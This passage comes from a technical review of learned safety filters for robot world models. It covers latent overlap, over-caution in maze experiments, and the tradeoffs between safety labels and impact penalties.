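One of their tests closely resembles the mug task. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase on the way. The training data contained 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which were failures. In the example they show, the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save, while their filter pulled the arm back in time. Their filter also had the fewest failures overall when the world model had only its ordinary errors. When they fed the model out-of-date images or changed its timing, the uncertainty-aware filter of Seo and colleagues had fewer failures than theirs, but often because the robot stalled.

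This method reacts to errors that have already happened. If the model has predicted everything correctly until the arm touches the vase, the method gives no warning that the model's next prediction, that the vase will just slide aside, is wrong.

Such errors are more dangerous with a planner, because its search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). Collecting more data from the situations the model gets wrong could reduce these errors. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) used signs of unreliable prediction to decide which data to collect, and adapted a world model to unfamiliar simulated environments with as few as 50 recordings. A robot that collected data this way in a real kitchen might have to break crockery to learn what happens.

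### Latents that force needless caution

Even with accurate predictions, a filter can be too cautious if the encoder gives safe and unsafe scenes nearly the same latent, because it then has to reject the safe scenes to avoid the unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues measured how cautious this makes the filter in their maze, where a ball has to avoid walls and a block.

Mootz and colleagues sorted recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken from similar latents. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose one cell contains 60 safe actions and 1 unsafe action, and another contains 40 safe actions and no unsafe ones. The overlap is 60 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the unsafe action only by refusing the whole first cell, so it has to refuse at least 60 percent of the safe actions. Mootz and colleagues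 prove that the overlap always equals the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse in order to refuse every unsafe one.

The overlap was 96 to 97 percent on the latent that the planner used. Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, with an overlap of 94 to 96 percent. The overlap was 44 to 46 percent for a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels.

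A real filter can make finer distinctions than one decision per cell, so they also trained a classifier on each latent. They set each classifier's threshold to let through about 2 percent of unsafe actions. The filter on the planner's latent blocked 30 percent of safe actions, the filter on the jointly trained latent blocked 32 percent, and the filter with its own encoder blocked 16 percent.

They then combined each filter with a planner that received its goal as an image. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked. This is one of the few tests of a safety filter on a goal-image planner, though the obstacles are fixed and the ball cannot break anything.

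| Filter based on | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Exact state of the maze | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The first two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the contact figures cover all 150. The filter with its own encoder prevented most contacts without reducing the number of goals reached, but it allowed more wall contacts than the filters that kept stopping the ball. These results come from one small maze, but they suggest that a robot given a goal image should not rely on its planner's latent to detect damage.

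A low average error rate can also include a high error rate for one kind of danger. The filter on the planner's latent let through about 2 percent of unsafe actions overall, but 15 percent of those where the block caused the danger. In a kitchen, a filter could meet its target while missing most of the accidents that involve the vase. The 2 percent also applies to random actions like those in the recordings, and a planner chooses its actions differently. No encoder can recover a hazard that the camera doesn't show, such as the overheated wax in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

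### Labels compared with a penalty on change

The main advantage of labels over an impact penalty is that they record which changes people consider bad. The arm in the clutter test could push and tilt the red blocks freely, whereas a penalty on displacement would have discouraged the movements it needed. Similarly, a robot can fry an egg without a special exception, because nobody would label a fried egg as damage. Labels can also cover harm that is easy to undo. If someone labels a bedside table without its heart tablets as unsafe, the filter can stop the robot from tidying the tablets away.

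But these labels apply to single states, and some damage shows only when a state is compared with an earlier one. If the robot throws away a newspaper, the counter looks as if the newspaper was never there, so both cases must get the same label. The reverse problem arises if a cat breaks the vase before the robot starts. Every scene the robot can reach then contains a broken vase, so the safety value is negative for every action. The filter would override the whole task, and its fallback would have no basis for choosing one movement over another. A designer could at least have the robot stop and call somebody when this happens. Seo and colleagues describe a similar rule, which halts the robot when even the fallback action leads somewhere unfamiliar.

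The main drawback of relying on examples is losing protection for things nobody thought to show. A filter trained only on broken vases may rate a crushed milk carton as safe, whereas an impact penalty based on the scenes a robot can still reach may protect the carton even if nobody mentioned it. Treating unfamiliar scenes as unsafe helps somewhat, but the filter may still accept a crushed carton because it doesn't look unfamiliar enough, and it will reject many harmless scenes that do.

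The protection may not extend to similar objects. When Nakamura and colleagues changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth, their filter still prevented spills, but it failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and more like paper. They suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar but that the world model had not learned how they move. An owner who wants the carton protected would therefore also need recordings of crushed cartons, and would again have to anticipate everything that could go wrong.
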